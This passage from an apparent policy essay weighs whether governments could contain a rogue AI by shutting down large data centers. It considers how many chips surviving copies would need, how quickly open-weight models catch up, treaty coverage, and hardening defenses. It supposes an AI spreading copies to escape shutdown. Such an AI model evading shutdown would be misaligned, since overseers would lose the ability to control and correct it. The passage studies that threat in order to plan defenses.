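He suggests that governments could combine the measures but warns that even this might not be enough. He mainly recommends preventing such an emergency and planning with other countries beforehand. Countries that had agreed on their roles could each act quickly on their own territory, without needing a single measure that covered the whole world.

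Vermeer's pessimistic findings are about a very difficult case. He assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines and that has deep access to important systems. The findings apply much less to an AI with copies on a few hundred rented servers, which the hosting companies could switch off one by one.

### Spread as a matter of degree

A shutdown could be useful in most of the cases between an AI confined to one building and an AI on every computer. Hendrycks's example of a company running 100,000 AI researchers shows how much the number of chips matters. If each researcher needed its own 32 chips, the company would need 3.2 million, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 has. A rogue AI with a thousand scattered chips could run about 31 researchers. The same chips could support more researchers in both cases, since one set can often handle several tasks at once. Closing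 the largest sites could therefore prevent an AI from doing research on itself at great speed, even if some copies survived.

The same shutdown would do little about dangers that need only one competent copy of a model, such as one that helps someone design a pathogen or find a flaw in a browser. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a few surviving servers could make a great many attempts.

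A shutdown may keep working against the newest and most dangerous models, because developers use additional compute to build better systems, and the most capable ones may continue to need large sites. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this, since the best models still come from companies with enormous clusters, and the largest open-weight model needs a small cluster just to run. But older models would escape a shutdown, and these keep getting more capable. Any dangerous abilities they gain remain dangerous even when they run on older chips. An ability that first appears in a leading company's model has typically reached open-weight models within three to ten months and gaming hardware within about a year.

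A shutdown could slow that process if it covered the right companies. The developers of the best open-weight models also train them in data centers, and some improve them by training on the answers of more capable models. If only the leading American companies stopped, Moonshot and Z.ai could catch up with them in months. If the Chinese developers stopped too, fewer new models would spread, and the weights already in circulation would improve more slowly. This favors a treaty over a national law, since no single government has authority over all of these companies.

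Officials would then have to deal with the copies they could not reach. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a shutdown would lengthen it. Defenders could use that time to fix software and protect power and water systems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenses could stop a superintelligent AI whenever it tried to do harm, even openly published AI would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has shown that such defenses are possible. Building them would probably also take a great deal of AI. Hugging Face, for example, needed an open-weight model to analyze the attack on its systems. If a government switched off every large data center, it would lose most of the computing power it needed for defense, so it would want to keep some running under close supervision.
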